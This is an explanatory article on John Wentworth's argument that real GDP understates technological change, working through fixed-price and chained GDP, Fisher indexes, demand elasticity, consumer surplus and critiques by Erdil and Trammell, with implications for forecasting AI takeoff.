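# John Wentworth's 2021 argument that real GDP understates technological change

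## The argument as Wentworth made it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Only final goods count, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for price changes, is the standard measure of economic growth, and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often use it to gauge technological change too. In October 2021, John Wentworth argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that real GDP is a very bad gauge of technological change because the usual calculation gives hardly any weight to the goods that technology has made cheap.

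Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. His post appeared on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, whose moderators selected it to highlight for readers. It ranked 61st of 149 posts in the site's later review of writing from 2021 (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 2023) and received an honorable mention worth $100 (*Prizes for the 2021 Review*, 2023). Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, made a related argument that real GDP can diverge from technological progress.

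### Nominal and real GDP

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises when people produce more and also when they charge more for the same things. By the figures in JoVE's teaching video *nominal vs real gdp*, US nominal GDP was over 54 times as large in 2024 as in 1960, mostly because of inflation. Real GDP, which is meant to change only when quantities change, grew by a factor of 6.7 over the same years, so prices rose about eightfold.

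The textbook way to remove the effect of price changes from GDP is the fixed-price method, which values every year's output at one year's prices. In an example from Federal Reserve Education's *GDP*, sellers produce 50,000 pizzas at $10 each in the first year and 60,000 at a higher price in the second. Their income rises by 80%, but at the first year's price, output rises from $500,000 to $600,000, so real growth is 20%.

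With a single good, either year's price gives the same growth rate, because the price cancels. An 80% rise in income on 60,000 pizzas implies a second-year price of $15. At that price, the two years' output is worth $750,000 and $900,000, which is again a 20% increase. With two goods whose relative prices change, the prices no longer cancel, and the choice of year can change the answer a great deal.

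### The puzzle

Wentworth began with a chart showing that US real GDP had grown roughly sixfold since 1960. This matches the official index, *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, which rose from 17.848 in 1960 to 109.791 in 2021, a factor of 6.15.

Wentworth thought that was far too low. He listed five things he had around him as he typed: a laptop that backed up his text halfway around the world, Spotify, noise-canceling earbuds, a smartphone with road maps of most of the planet, and an internet connection. He guessed that the equivalent of any one of these in 1960 would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have supplied it at all. He concluded that, based on those five things alone, real GDP "ought to have grown by a factor of hundreds".

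The guess is crude, and it ignores that GDP counts a year's production while a laptop lasts for several years. But if all five things last five years, and a fifth of their cost is counted each year, they still come to a hundred 1960 incomes per person per year. Accounting for durability therefore doesn't bring the figure down to six.

Wentworth argued that his intuition and the official statistic were based on different prices. He had been valuing the goods of 2021 at what they would have cost in 1960, while statisticians, he said, value the goods of 1960 at close to today's prices. The two methods give very different results when some goods have become far cheaper.

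### Apples and brass

To show how this happens, Wentworth imagined an economy with two goods, apples and brass. Between year 0 and year 1, someone discovers a much better way to make brass. The price of brass falls by a factor of ten, and people produce and consume five times as much of it. The price and quantity of apples stay the same.

| | Apple price | Apple quantity | Brass price | Brass quantity |
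|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 units | $1 | 3 units |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 units | $0.10 | 15 units |

The fixed-price method then gives two answers, depending on whose prices the statistician takes.

| | Value of year 0 output | Value of year 1 output | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At year 0 prices | $3 + $3 = $6 | $3 + $15 = $18 | 3 |
| At year 1 prices | $3 + $0.30 = $3.30 | $3 + $1.50 = $4.50 | 1.36 |

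The quantities are the same in both rows. Growth is 200% at the old prices and 36% at the new ones.

The growth factor is a weighted average of the growth in each good, where a good's weight is its share of year 0 output at the chosen prices. Apple output stayed the same, a factor of 1, and brass output grew by a factor of 5. At the old prices brass makes up half of year 0 output, so the growth factor is (½ × 1) + (½ × 5) = 3. At the new prices the same three units of brass are worth 30 cents out of $3.30, so brass's weight falls to one eleventh and the growth factor is (10/11 × 1) + (1/11 × 5) = 1.36.

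A bigger breakthrough makes the effect stronger. If the price of brass fell to a tenth of a cent, with the same quantities as in Wentworth's table, growth at the old prices would still be a factor of 3, while growth at the new prices would be a factor of 1.004, or 0.4%. This depends on how buyers respond. If they bought so much more brass at that price that they still spent $3 a year on it, growth at the new prices would be close to a factor of 2. A cheap good drops out of the figure almost entirely only if total spending on it also shrinks, as in Wentworth's table, where spending on brass halves from $3 to $1.50.

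Wentworth also wrote that real GDP is not nominal GDP divided by inflation. This is true of the order of the steps in the textbook method, but it makes the two sound more different than they are. In his example, nominal GDP falls from $6 to $4.50, a factor of 0.75. Real growth by a factor of 3 therefore implies that prices fell to 25% of their old level, and real growth by a factor of 1.36 implies that they fell to 55%. Dividing 0.75 by either price index (called a GDP deflator) gives back the matching growth factor. The choice of prices used to calculate real GDP therefore also determines the inflation rate.

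### From brass to transistors

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Statisticians calculate real GDP at recent prices.
2. At recent prices, a good whose price has collapsed gets very little weight.
3. So the growth of real GDP mostly tracks the output of the goods that technology has "revolutionized" least.
4. So a smooth real GDP curve is no evidence that technology has advanced smoothly.

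For the first premise, Wentworth relied on Wikipedia, which listed the UN's trade and development body as using 2005 prices, FRED as using 2009 prices, and the World Bank as having recently moved from 2005 to 2010. These updates matter to his argument because each time an agency brings its reference year forward, it recalculates past GDP at newer prices, and goods that have become cheap in the meantime lose weight in the historical record. In the toy economy, a statistician who had published growth of 200% at year 0 prices would revise it to 36% after the update, even though the data on apples and brass had not changed. Wentworth knew of no one who calculates real GDP at prices from long ago, and he thought it would be hard to do in practice because someone would have to estimate the price of a smartphone in 1960.

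He added a disclaimer to this premise, noting that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produced the numbers in his chart, had replaced fixed prices with "chaining" in 1996. Chaining measures growth between neighboring years at those years' prices and multiplies the results together. He said he had "played around with it a bit" and thought the qualitative conclusion about the long run was much the same.

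The second premise is the arithmetic of the brass example, and the third extends it to the whole economy. "Revolutionized" means that the cost of producing a good has fallen a great deal. The word "mostly" is needed because real GDP at recent prices also counts the goods that were revolutionized. In the table, technology left apples alone and apple output doesn't grow, so all of the 36% comes from brass. The claim has to be that the unchanged goods gain weight as the price gap widens, until what happens to the cheap good hardly affects real GDP.

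Electronics are the real case that Wentworth had in mind. Without data, he guessed that the price of a transistor had fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. At 1960 prices, he wrote, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. At recent prices, they're worth the retail price of the chip, and all the transistors in the world in 1960 were worth practically nothing. (His two guesses are inconsistent. If a chip's transistors would have cost, say, $5 billion in 1960, a trillionfold fall would put the chip at half a cent. A hundred-millionfold fall, which would put it at $50, is closer and supports the argument just as well.) Whatever is expensive now dominates the real GDP of 1960 at recent prices, and his example was real estate. For GDP, that means new construction and housing rent, since reselling an existing building adds no production.

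In a follow-up, *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), Wentworth drew the same contrast using 1984 and 2024 prices. At 1984 prices, GDP has grown by several orders of magnitude since 1984, and practically all of the growth is in electronics. At 2024 prices, digital electronics made before about 2004 are worth almost nothing, so they contributed almost no growth throughout the internet boom.

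The fourth step is that if the GDP curve would look nearly the same with or without an electronics revolution, no one can tell from the curve whether one happened. Wentworth did think that smooth curves carry some information. Even after a correction for population, they show slow and steady growth in the output of the things that technology has not transformed, which is not obvious.

### What he drew from it

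The first of his two takeaways concerned AI takeoff, the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Wentworth had sometimes heard people invoke the "god of straight lines". They argued that real GDP has grown very smoothly for a long time, through several huge shifts in technology and society. Something must be keeping the line straight, they reasoned, so AI will probably arrive without a sudden jump too. Wentworth's own reasoning about AI led him to expect a fairly sudden jump, but he had considered the historical record pretty strong evidence against one. After working through the calculation, he thought he could learn "basically-nothing" from that record about AI takeoff.

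Wentworth also argued that real GDP would still look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at post-jump prices and there would probably be something that AI had not made cheap. His example was paintings by the old masters, though he allowed that their prices could drop too if no humans were left to want them. The example is awkward because GDP counts new production, which excludes old paintings, but any service that stayed scarce would work instead. A LessWrong member who reviewed *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* reported using it every few weeks against people who say that AI will clearly raise GDP drastically before it kills everyone. The reviewer concluded that GDP can't serve as a "fire alarm", even if takeoff is slow. The argument also matters for the best-known definition of a slow takeoff, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano,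 which counts doublings of world output.

As evidence, the takeaway is modest. It removes a reason to expect gradual progress and supplies no reason to expect a jump.

Wentworth's other takeaway was about stagnation, and it built on a point from Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress. Crawford observed that nearly every major industry was advancing quickly a century or two ago, while basically only information technology has done so over the past thirty years. If real GDP mostly reflects goods that technology has not changed, it should capture this kind of slowdown fairly well. Wentworth's example was housing. Between about the 1830s and the 1960s, builders gained balloon framing, standard lumber sizes, plywood, platform framing and indoor plumbing, and homeownership came within reach of most of the working class. Most new American houses are still built by much the same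 methods as in the second half of the twentieth century.

US growth figures are consistent with Crawford's explanation. In the index from FRED, real GDP grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 1961 to 1981, 3.3% from 1981 to 2001 and 2.1% from 2001 to 2021. But a slowdown has many other possible causes, and slower population growth accounts for part of this one because the index covers total output. Wentworth also noticed a timing problem, since he reckoned that progress had narrowed to information technology thirty or forty years earlier, not twenty. He attributed the lag to chaining, because a boom in one sector lifts chained GDP growth for a few years before the sector's prices fall far enough to shrink its weight.

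The toy economy shows why breadth matters so much. If apples and brass had both risen by 50%, real GDP would have grown by a factor of 1.5 whichever year's prices were used, compared with 1.36 at year 1 prices when brass alone rises fivefold. This is in tension with what Wentworth said about AI. A technology that made production cheaper in nearly every industry would be more like the changes of the nineteenth century than like the transistor, and by his own account of stagnation, real GDP should reflect it. His prediction of a smooth curve after a jump holds only if the part of the economy that AI doesn't affect is large enough, in money terms, to keep total growth low.

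On 14 October 2021 Wentworth added an update in response to comments. Several readers had objected that nobody is hundreds of times better off than in 1960, whatever a laptop would have cost then. He agreed that GDP at 1960 prices is no better a proxy for growth in welfare than GDP at recent prices, since price is "just generally not a great proxy for value", and he quoted a commenter's remark that GDP measures economic activity more than value. But he wrote that GDP at 1960 prices does show how crazy the present would look to someone from the 1960s, so GDP at today's prices is roughly the right thing to extrapolate to judge how crazy the future will look from here. It is open to dispute whether old prices can show even that. He also stood by both takeaways and by the description of real GDP as a measure of growth in the least-revolutionized goods, but added that this description holds "over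 long times and large changes".

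## How official real GDP treats goods that become cheap

Wentworth's first premise, that statisticians calculate real GDP at recent prices, does not hold for the chart he began with. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) switched to chaining, also called chain-weighting, in 1996, largely because using fixed prices worked badly for computers. Wentworth thought the switch made little difference over the long run. The size of the difference depends on how much more of a good people buy as it gets cheaper.

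### Why the United States gave up fixed prices

Under the old method, BEA valued goods at the prices of a base year, which it moved forward about every five years. This worked well enough while relative prices changed slowly. But from 1985 to 1995, the price of office and computing machinery fell by an average of 11% a year and real purchases of it rose by 20.9% a year, according to *Chain-weighting*, a December 1995 Federal Reserve Bank of New York briefing by Steindel. With 1987 as the base year, a computer sold in 1995 still counted at its 1987 price.

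To illustrate the problem, Steindel described a factory that makes widgets. In 1987 a computer sells for more than a widget, and by 1995 the two sell for the same price. If the factory switches to making computers in 1995, using the same materials and labor, its output is worth no more than before, but real GDP measured at 1987 prices rises.

By the late 1990s, the choice of base year could greatly change measured growth. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), Whelan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculated US real GDP growth for 1998 as 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. These figures probably understate the spread, because he had to use broader categories of goods than BEA does. At 1992 prices, for example, he got 5.5%, while BEA's unpublished estimate was 6.6%.

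Wentworth is right that old prices make growth look enormous and that each update of the base year shrinks it. Steindel noted that average growth for 1982–88 dropped by 0.3 percentage points a year when BEA moved the base from 1982 to 1987. BEA already knew about the error Wentworth described. In July 1995, Landefeld and Parker announced the agency's remedy, chain-weighting, in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*. They explained that fixed prices overstate growth in the years after the base year and understate it in the years before. The understatement is what Wentworth complained about 26 years later.

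Steindel's briefing has a two-good example that shows how much chain-weighting changes measured growth. Computer output doubles and the price of a computer halves every five years, while potato chip output rises slowly from 10,000 bags to 13,000. Total growth from 1977 to 1992 is 253% at 1977 prices, 53% at 1992 prices, and 108% under a simplified form of chain-weighting.

### The Fisher index

To compare two neighboring years, BEA calculates growth twice, once at each year's prices, and takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product). Economists call the result a Fisher index, after Irving Fisher, who popularized it in 1922. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later years:

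Fisher growth factor = √[(Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀)]

The first ratio measures growth at the earlier prices and the second at the later prices. For Wentworth's apples and brass these are 3 and 1.364, so the Fisher index is √(3 × 1.364) ≈ 2.02. In a note published with Landefeld and Parker's article, Jack Triplett justified the averaging by arguing that the two years' prices are equally valid for valuing the change.

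Swapping the roles of prices and quantities in the formula turns it into a price index. The two price indexes for apples and brass were 0.55 and 0.25, so the Fisher price index is √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 0.371. Nominal GDP changed by a factor of 0.75, and dividing that by 0.371 again gives 2.02. As Whelan pointed out, the ratio of nominal GDP to Fisher real GDP is always a Fisher price index.

In practice, BEA also starts by dividing the money spent on each narrow category of goods by a price index for that category, which gives a quantity. It then combines the quantities into a total.

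### What other agencies do

Labels such as "chained 2009 dollars" cause some of the confusion about who uses fixed prices. Wentworth had read that FRED used 2009 prices, but 2009 is only the reference year. BEA sets real GDP equal to nominal GDP in that year and applies the chained growth rates forward and backward from there. Choosing a different reference year rescales the whole series but doesn't change any growth rate.

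Wentworth also had the impression that most places still used fixed prices. A commenter on his post replied that Canada had switched to chaining in 1997, Australia in 1998 and the UK in 2003, and quoted an OECD publication's statement that nearly all OECD members had done the same.

Statistical offices work from a common manual, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, which the UN Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025. A draft of the relevant chapter, *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, recommends measuring GDP growth with a Fisher index for each pair of years, chained over longer periods. Chained growth at the earlier year's prices alone is an acceptable substitute. The draft advises against using one base year throughout a long series, and says that applying today's weights to the distant past is just as inappropriate as applying old weights to the present.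 The IMF gave much the same advice in its 2017 manual.

The World Bank's world and country figures, published as *GDP (constant 2015 US$)*, mix methods. The bank takes each country's own real GDP, however that country calculated it, and rescales it to 2015, so most of the figures don't use the fixed-price method that the name suggests. In a method note reproduced by Our World in Data (2025), the bank explains that rescaling changes each country's weight in regional totals, so growth rates for groups of countries can differ between editions. It also warns that some developing countries have not updated their base year for many years. Their figures probably err in the opposite direction from the one that worried Wentworth, because an old base year gives too much weight to whatever has become cheap since.

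### A gradual fall in price

Technology usually takes years to make something ten times cheaper, and chaining updates the prices used to weight goods along the way. Over a short period, chained growth is the average growth rate of the quantities of individual goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. In Trammell's example, if a good makes up 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total.

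Chained components do not add up to the chained total, so subtracting a good's real output from real GDP can badly misstate the good's contribution. Whelan showed this with computers. US real GDP grew by 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998, but subtracting real computer output leaves apparent growth of only 2.1%. This understates growth in the rest of the economy because the subtraction values computers at their 1992 prices, while chained GDP values them at the much lower prices of the time.

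Suppose, then, that brass gets cheaper little by little, and that each tenfold fall in its price raises the quantity fivefold, as in Wentworth's table. The price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent, is then about 0.7 throughout. Apples stay as they were. Adding up all the small steps gives this:

| Brass price | Brass quantity | Brass share of spending | Chained real GDP (start = 1) |
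|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3 | 50% | 1.00 |
| $0.10 | 15 | 33% | 1.95 |
| $0.01 | 75 | 20% | 2.98 |
| $0.001 | 375 | 11% | 3.80 |
| $0.0001 | 1,875 | 6% | 4.34 |

Every row has five times as much brass as the row above, but the growth it adds shrinks from 95% to 53%, 28% and 14%. There is also a ceiling. If ε is the elasticity, the sum of the steps comes to:

Chained growth factor = (total spending at the start ÷ total spending at the end)^(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

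For the first tenfold fall in the price of brass, the growth factor is (6 ÷ 4.5)^2.32 ≈ 1.95. Total spending cannot drop below the $3 that people spend on apples, so the growth factor cannot exceed (6 ÷ 3)^2.32 = 5, however cheap brass becomes.

Chaining makes a large difference in the bottom row. Real GDP has grown by a factor of 313 at the original prices and 1.06 at the latest prices, which is the near-disappearance that Wentworth described. The chained figure is 4.34. Brass made most of its contribution while it was still expensive enough to matter in people's budgets, and later price falls don't remove that growth from the chained figure.

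A chained index also depends on how quickly the price falls. If the whole ten-thousandfold fall took place between one year and the next, there would be no intermediate prices to use, and the Fisher index would be √(313 × 1.06) ≈ 18. A sudden fall in price can therefore raise the index much more than a gradual fall to the same price. This difference matters for a jump in AI, which could make some prices fall suddenly.

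### Three kinds of demand

Brass came to count for less in real GDP because buyers spent less and less on it, but spending on other goods may not fall this way. Suppose a good starts with 1% of spending and its price falls by a factor of a trillion (Wentworth's guess for the transistor), while the price and quantity of everything else stay constant.

| Elasticity | Rise in quantity | Final share of spending | Chained growth of real GDP |
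|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 250 million times | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 1 | A trillion times | 1% | 32% |
| 1.5 | A quintillion times | 99.99% | About a trillion times |

If the elasticity is below 1, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, so the good's share of spending shrinks toward zero and its total contribution to real GDP has a limit. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share stays constant and the good adds to growth for as long as its quantity rises, but at a 1% share even a trillionfold rise adds only about a third to real GDP. If the elasticity is above 1, spending on the good grows as it gets cheaper until the good makes up nearly the whole economy, and real GDP then tracks the most revolutionized good.

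*Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, a 2002 Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, illustrates the middle case with an economy that makes 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. If people always split their spending evenly between the two, chained growth stays just under 5% a year forever. Fixed-price growth at the first year's prices also starts at 5%, but it rises as the growing number of computers is still valued at the old price, and after 25 years it's above 9%.

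In Steindel's figures for 1985 to 1995, the price of computing machinery fell 11% a year while the quantity rose 20.9%, so spending on it grew by 7 or 8% a year. This isn't a clean measure of elasticity, because a growing economy buys more equipment at any price, but it does mean that computers' share of GDP was not shrinking in that decade the way brass's does. No good can keep an elasticity above 1 indefinitely as its price falls, because spending on it would eventually take up the whole economy. A product can easily start out above 1 and drop below it once people have about as much of it as they want.

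Wentworth's claim holds only when the elasticity is below 1. In the comments under his post he accepted roughly this limit, restricting the claim to revolutions "for which price falls more than consumption increases". For such goods, chained real GDP reflects the early part of a revolution and then very little, so nobody could tell from the later part of the curve whether the price had fallen a thousandfold or a trillionfold. His claim that real GDP ignores cheap goods "in hindsight" doesn't hold, at least for the United States and other countries that use chained GDP.

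This also better explains why the US economy has grown only sixfold since 1960. Electronics probably took up too small a part of total spending, during the years when their output grew fastest, for even a huge increase to raise the share-weighted average much. Recent prices can't be the reason, because the series doesn't use them for earlier years.

### Broad and narrow progress

At the new prices, a 50% rise in the output of both apples and brass multiplies real GDP by 1.5, compared with 1.36 for a fivefold rise in brass alone. A commenter on the post imagined productivity doubling and prices halving for both goods, and suggested that this helps to explain why GDP grew faster in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than it does now.

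With chaining, the brass revolution raises real GDP more than the broad improvement does. The broad improvement still multiplies real GDP by 1.5, since relative prices haven't changed, but the brass revolution multiplies it by 2.02 as a single step and 1.95 as a gradual change. The brass figures are large because brass made up half of all spending at the start and its output rose fivefold.

After four rounds, the broad improvement has multiplied real GDP by 5.06, more than brass alone could even if it became free. Wentworth's explanation of stagnation can therefore hold even when real GDP isn't calculated at fixed prices, as long as the industries that boomed had elasticities below 1 and the boom lasted long enough for their shares to shrink.

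### Growth that depends on the route

Chaining has a defect of its own, and Wentworth built a joke around it in August 2024. In *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, he described an economy with two goods, A and B, that ends up exactly where it began. (The spending column follows from his prices and amounts.)

| Year | Price of A | Amount of A | Price of B | Amount of B | Total spending | Growth factor |
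|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 10 | $10 | 1 | $20 | |
| 2 | $1 | 1 | $10 | 10 | $101 | 5.05 |
| 3 | $10 | 1 | $1 | 10 | $20 | 1 |
| 4 | $10 | 10 | $1 | 1 | $101 | 5.05 |
| 5 | $1 | 10 | $10 | 1 | $20 | 1 |

Multiplying the yearly factors gives 5.05 × 1 × 5.05 × 1 ≈ 25.5, or growth of about 2,450% in four years, although prices and quantities are the same in year 5 as in year 1. Wentworth jokingly recommended the method to politicians who want high growth without changing anything. A direct comparison of year 1 with year 5 would show no growth.

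The arithmetic is right, but no one with stable preferences would buy this way. In year 2 the buyers spend $101 on one unit of A and ten of B, when ten of A and one of B would have cost $20, so they evidently prefer the first basket. In year 4 they spend $101 on ten of A and one of B, when the basket they preferred two years earlier would have cost $20. The example therefore shows only that chaining can go badly wrong when tastes flip back and forth along with prices.

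National accountants know about this weakness. The United Nations drafters warn in their chapter that chaining does worse than a direct comparison when prices and quantities move one way and then back, and they rule it out for quarterly data that still contain seasonal swings. They recommend it for annual data because the forces behind long-run price changes, such as technological progress and rising incomes, seldom reverse.

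In August 2026 Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave an example that is harder to dismiss, because people's preferences in it never change. Their economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once quartets are established, their number grows by 1% a year. People gain less and less from additional food, so they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. Real GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%, even though everyone is better off than they would have been with food alone.

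If the quartets then disappear, real GDP can only fall further, and people are left with exactly the food they would have had if no one had invented quartets. As a rough example, if established quartets take up half of spending, on average, for fifty years, food output rises more than elevenfold in that time. Real GDP rises only a little over fourfold, and then drops when the quartets disappear.

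Trammell also found that this can't happen when everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that a person with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. Chained growth, measured continuously, then matches the growth of a single index that depends only on the quantities people consume now. But a starving person spends a larger fraction of income on food than a rich one. When spending shares change with income, the order in which goods improve affects how much each improvement counts. Much of the growth in food came while quartets took up part of the budget, so it counted for less than it would have in a world without music.

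## What new and cheaper goods are worth

The claim that real GDP understates progress requires comparing GDP with some other measure of progress. Wentworth's post and his replies to readers use three: how much consumers gain, what technology can do, and how strange the present would look to someone from the past. These measures can differ. If someone learned to make paper clips a million times more cheaply, it would be a huge advance in technology, but consumers would gain very little and most people would never notice.

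Wentworth's opening puzzle and his takeaway about AI are both mainly about technology. In the puzzle, he guessed what his laptop and phone would have cost to make in 1960, and the takeaway concerns whether technology advances smoothly. But his discussion of stagnation includes a claim about what people gain, that the internet is "pretty awesome" and real GDP basically fails to show it. In his update, he gave up on measuring welfare and defended old prices as a guide to how "crazy" the present would look from 1960.

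### Shrinking weight and missed surplus

Real GDP can miss the value of new and cheaper goods in two ways that people often confuse. First, it gives less weight to goods that have become cheap. Second, when a new good first appears at a low price, it doesn't count the consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay).

Suppose people spend $100,000 a year, and the prices of everything they already buy stay constant. A company invents a gadget. Nobody would buy it at $100, and each dollar off the price sells one more. If the company launches it at $40, people buy 60 and pay $2,400, which they would otherwise have spent on other things. The buyers would have paid between $40 and almost $100 each, or about $70 on average, so the gadgets are worth about $4,200 to them. The consumer surplus is the difference between that value and what they paid, or about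 $1,800.

Real GDP doesn't rise. Total spending is still $100,000, and the price index doesn't change, because statistical offices usually compare only goods that were on sale in both periods, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues explain in *GDP-B* (2023). If the company had launched the gadget at $100 and cut the price to $40 in small steps, chained real GDP would have risen by about $1,800, or 1.8%, because each cut would have counted as a fall in the price of something people were already buying. Trammell noted that the problem is worst when a good is free from the start, as software often is.

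If the price then falls gradually from $40 to $1, consumers gain about another $3,100, and chained real GDP rises by about that much. At $1, they spend only $99 a year on gadgets. If gadgets then became a thousand times cheaper, real GDP would rise by only about $100. Consumers would gain only that much too, because they already have nearly as many gadgets as they want. Gadgets' tiny weight in real GDP is therefore right for measuring what consumers gain, and is a defect only if real GDP is supposed to reflect how far the technology has advanced.

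### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil made this argument in general form in the comments under Wentworth's post. Let u be a person's well-being (economists call it utility), cₖ the amount of good k that the person consumes, pₖ the price of good k measured in units of good 1, and t time. Then:

(du/dt) ÷ (∂u/∂c₁) = Σ pₖ × (dcₖ/dt)

The left side is how fast well-being is rising, measured in units of good 1. The right side multiplies the increase in each good by its price and adds up the results, which is essentially the change in real GDP. The two are equal because people adjust what they buy until relative prices match what one more unit of each good is worth to them. If a unit of brass costs a tenth as much as a unit of apples, one more unit of brass is worth a tenth of a unit of apples to its buyers, and real GDP counts it at that value.

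Erdil pointed out that the formula works only over short intervals, because a price reflects the value of the next unit, not of all the earlier ones. Prices also show which of two baskets people prefer, but not by how much. Real GDP therefore can't measure how much life has improved since 1960 without further assumptions. Erdil thought it would be a perfect measure of welfare only if people always spent fixed shares of their budgets on each good, but the weaker condition of homothetic preferences, which Trammell described, is enough.

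Wentworth said he basically agreed with this, and that his takeaways mostly didn't treat GDP as a measure of value to consumers. Erdil replied that, in that case, a big fall in production cost isn't very interesting. Wine made in 2058 is impossible to produce today at any cost and will suddenly be cheap in 2058, but nobody would call 2058 a crazy year because of that. Wentworth objected that Erdil was confusing production cost with what buyers would pay. A pallet of 2058 wine would sell for a finite price today, perhaps not even a high one. The production cost differs from that price only because nobody can make the wine yet.

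Erdil avoided Wentworth's objection by switching to something people already do, which is landing a spacecraft on Mars and keeping it running there. The cost of doing this could fall by a factor of a billion without consumers gaining anything close to that.

Wentworth fell back on his narrower claim, that the real GDP curve hides revolutions in goods whose price falls by more than their consumption rises. As the brass example showed, this is true of chained GDP only in the later part of a revolution. Within that limit both men are right, because they were answering different questions. Erdil's formula shows that real GDP weights a cheap good as consumers do, while Wentworth argues that nobody can infer the state of the technology from that weight.

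During the exchange, Wentworth wrote that anyone trying to judge how strange the future will be should look at what goods are worth to consumers and ignore what they cost to make. This undercuts his own puzzle, which is based on production costs.

### Unobtainium and the hundredfold figure

Another commenter disputed the claim that real GDP "ought to have grown by a factor of hundreds". They imagined a country where no one can get unobtainium, a rare and fairly useless mineral, at any price. Then someone finds a deposit, and soon many citizens own unobtainium paper holders. Measured at the old price, GDP has grown infinitely, yet most people would swap their paper holders for something more useful. The commenter thought computers were similar, since anyone would trade an iPhone for a house and no one can get a hundred houses for one.

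Wentworth answered that in 1960 a rich person might well have given a hundred houses for an iPhone. The commenter replied that this might be true of one iPhone but not of a hundred, and that the whole United States of 1960 could not have paid a hundred times its total wealth for all of today's technology. Wentworth conceded that "the hundredfold growth is a drastic overestimate, no matter how we slice it". He maintained that today's price is still too low a measure of the iPhone's value, because the first few iPhones are worth far more than the last few.

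Both errors show up in the gadget example. Once the price falls to $1, the 99 gadgets are worth about $5,000 to their owners. Valuing them at the latest price gives $99, and valuing them at the original $100 gives $9,900. The old-price method overstates their worth because it values all 99 at what the keenest buyer would pay for the first one. With a straight-line demand curve, the overstatement is at most a factor of two. It can be far larger if a few buyers would pay enormous sums and everyone else very little, as with computers in 1960.

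### Do old prices show how strange the future will look?

In a 2025 comment, Trammell gave a counterexample to Wentworth's proposal to use output at old prices as a guide to how crazy the future will look. Suppose that next year someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply, and someone else builds a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices could grow enormously without the world looking crazy. If caviar costs $1,000 a kilogram today and a car burns two tonnes of it a year, each driver's fuel would count as $2 million of output a year, even though people would be driving just as they do now.

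In 2026 Trammell used a bigger example, based on Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which the oceans freeze into a substance called ice-nine. If they had turned into orange juice instead, output measured at base-year prices would have exploded. The oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometers of water, so at $2 a liter the juice would be worth over 20 million times the world's yearly output. Trammell concluded that people near the sea would get free juice, which would be odd, but that the economy would not really have exploded. The example is less clean than the caviar car, because a world with oceans of juice would look very strange, though not 20 million times richer.

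The proposal doesn't work as a measure of strangeness. A high 1960 price for a single smartphone is a fair sign that a smartphone would have amazed people in 1960. Multiplying that price by hundreds of millions of phones adds nothing, because the amazement doesn't grow with each phone, and the total can be just as large for something as dull as fuel. Trammell tentatively suggested that ordinary real GDP growth, the figure Wentworth wanted to replace, might do better. If a good's share of people's spending roughly matches its share of their attention, then weighting by spending shares gives a passable index of how fast the world feels like it's changing.

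### Asking people what they would give up

One reader suggested adding up what buyers would pay for each unit along the demand curve, which gives the $5,000 for the gadgets. Wentworth agreed that this is the right way to estimate total surplus but doubted that surplus is much use for forecasting AI. Economists have tried to measure the surplus from free goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds an estimate of the value of new and free goods to conventional GDP.

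In their main test, in 2016 and 2017, they offered each of 2,885 American Facebook users a choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $1,000. To make people answer honestly, they carried out the choice for one participant in every 200 and checked whether those who took the money stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $42.17 to give it up for a month, or about $506 a year.

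Adding Facebook raises measured growth from 2003 to 2017 by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year, depending on the method. The higher figure relies on an estimate that nobody would have wanted Facebook at a price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars. Other reasonable approaches put that price at $780 and $8,126. Over that range, growth including Facebook is between 1.84% and 2.20% a year, compared with 1.83% without it, so the correction could be almost zero or large for a single website.

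Brynjolfsson and colleagues also considered improvements to existing goods. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 phone with an equally good camera in it. The buyer is $200 better off, but spending on the two goods falls by $200, so measured GDP falls unless statisticians adjust for the better phone. US statisticians began making such adjustments for phones only in January 2018. Brynjolfsson's team estimated that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in welfare, but this figure is rough because it's based on how people in a Dutch university laboratory valued their phone cameras.

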